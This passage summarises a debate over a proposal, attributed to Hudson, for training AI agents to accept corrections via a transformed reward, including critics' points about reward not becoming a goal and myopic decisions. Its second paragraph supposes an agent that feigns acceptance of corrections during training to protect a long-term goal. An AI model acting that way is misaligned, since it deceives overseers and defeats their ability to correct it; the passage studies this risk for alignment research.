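A critic raised Turner's point that reward needn't become the agent's goal. Hudson agreed that current models probably don't optimise for reward, and replied that a model without goals has less reason to resist correction. Hudson also argued that the transformed reward reinforces accepting corrections at every step, so it should make accepting them a habit even in a model without goals. The critic also questioned the assumption that an agent considers only what its present action will cause. Hudson expects training to produce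 agents that decide this way, but would make this part of the specification if training failed to do so.

The order in which an agent learns may matter too. If it acquires a long-term goal before it learns to accept corrections, it could accept them during training to protect that goal. It would then earn the same reward as an agent that had adopted the transformed goal. Hudson therefore recommends training for corrigibility as early as possible, ideally from the start.
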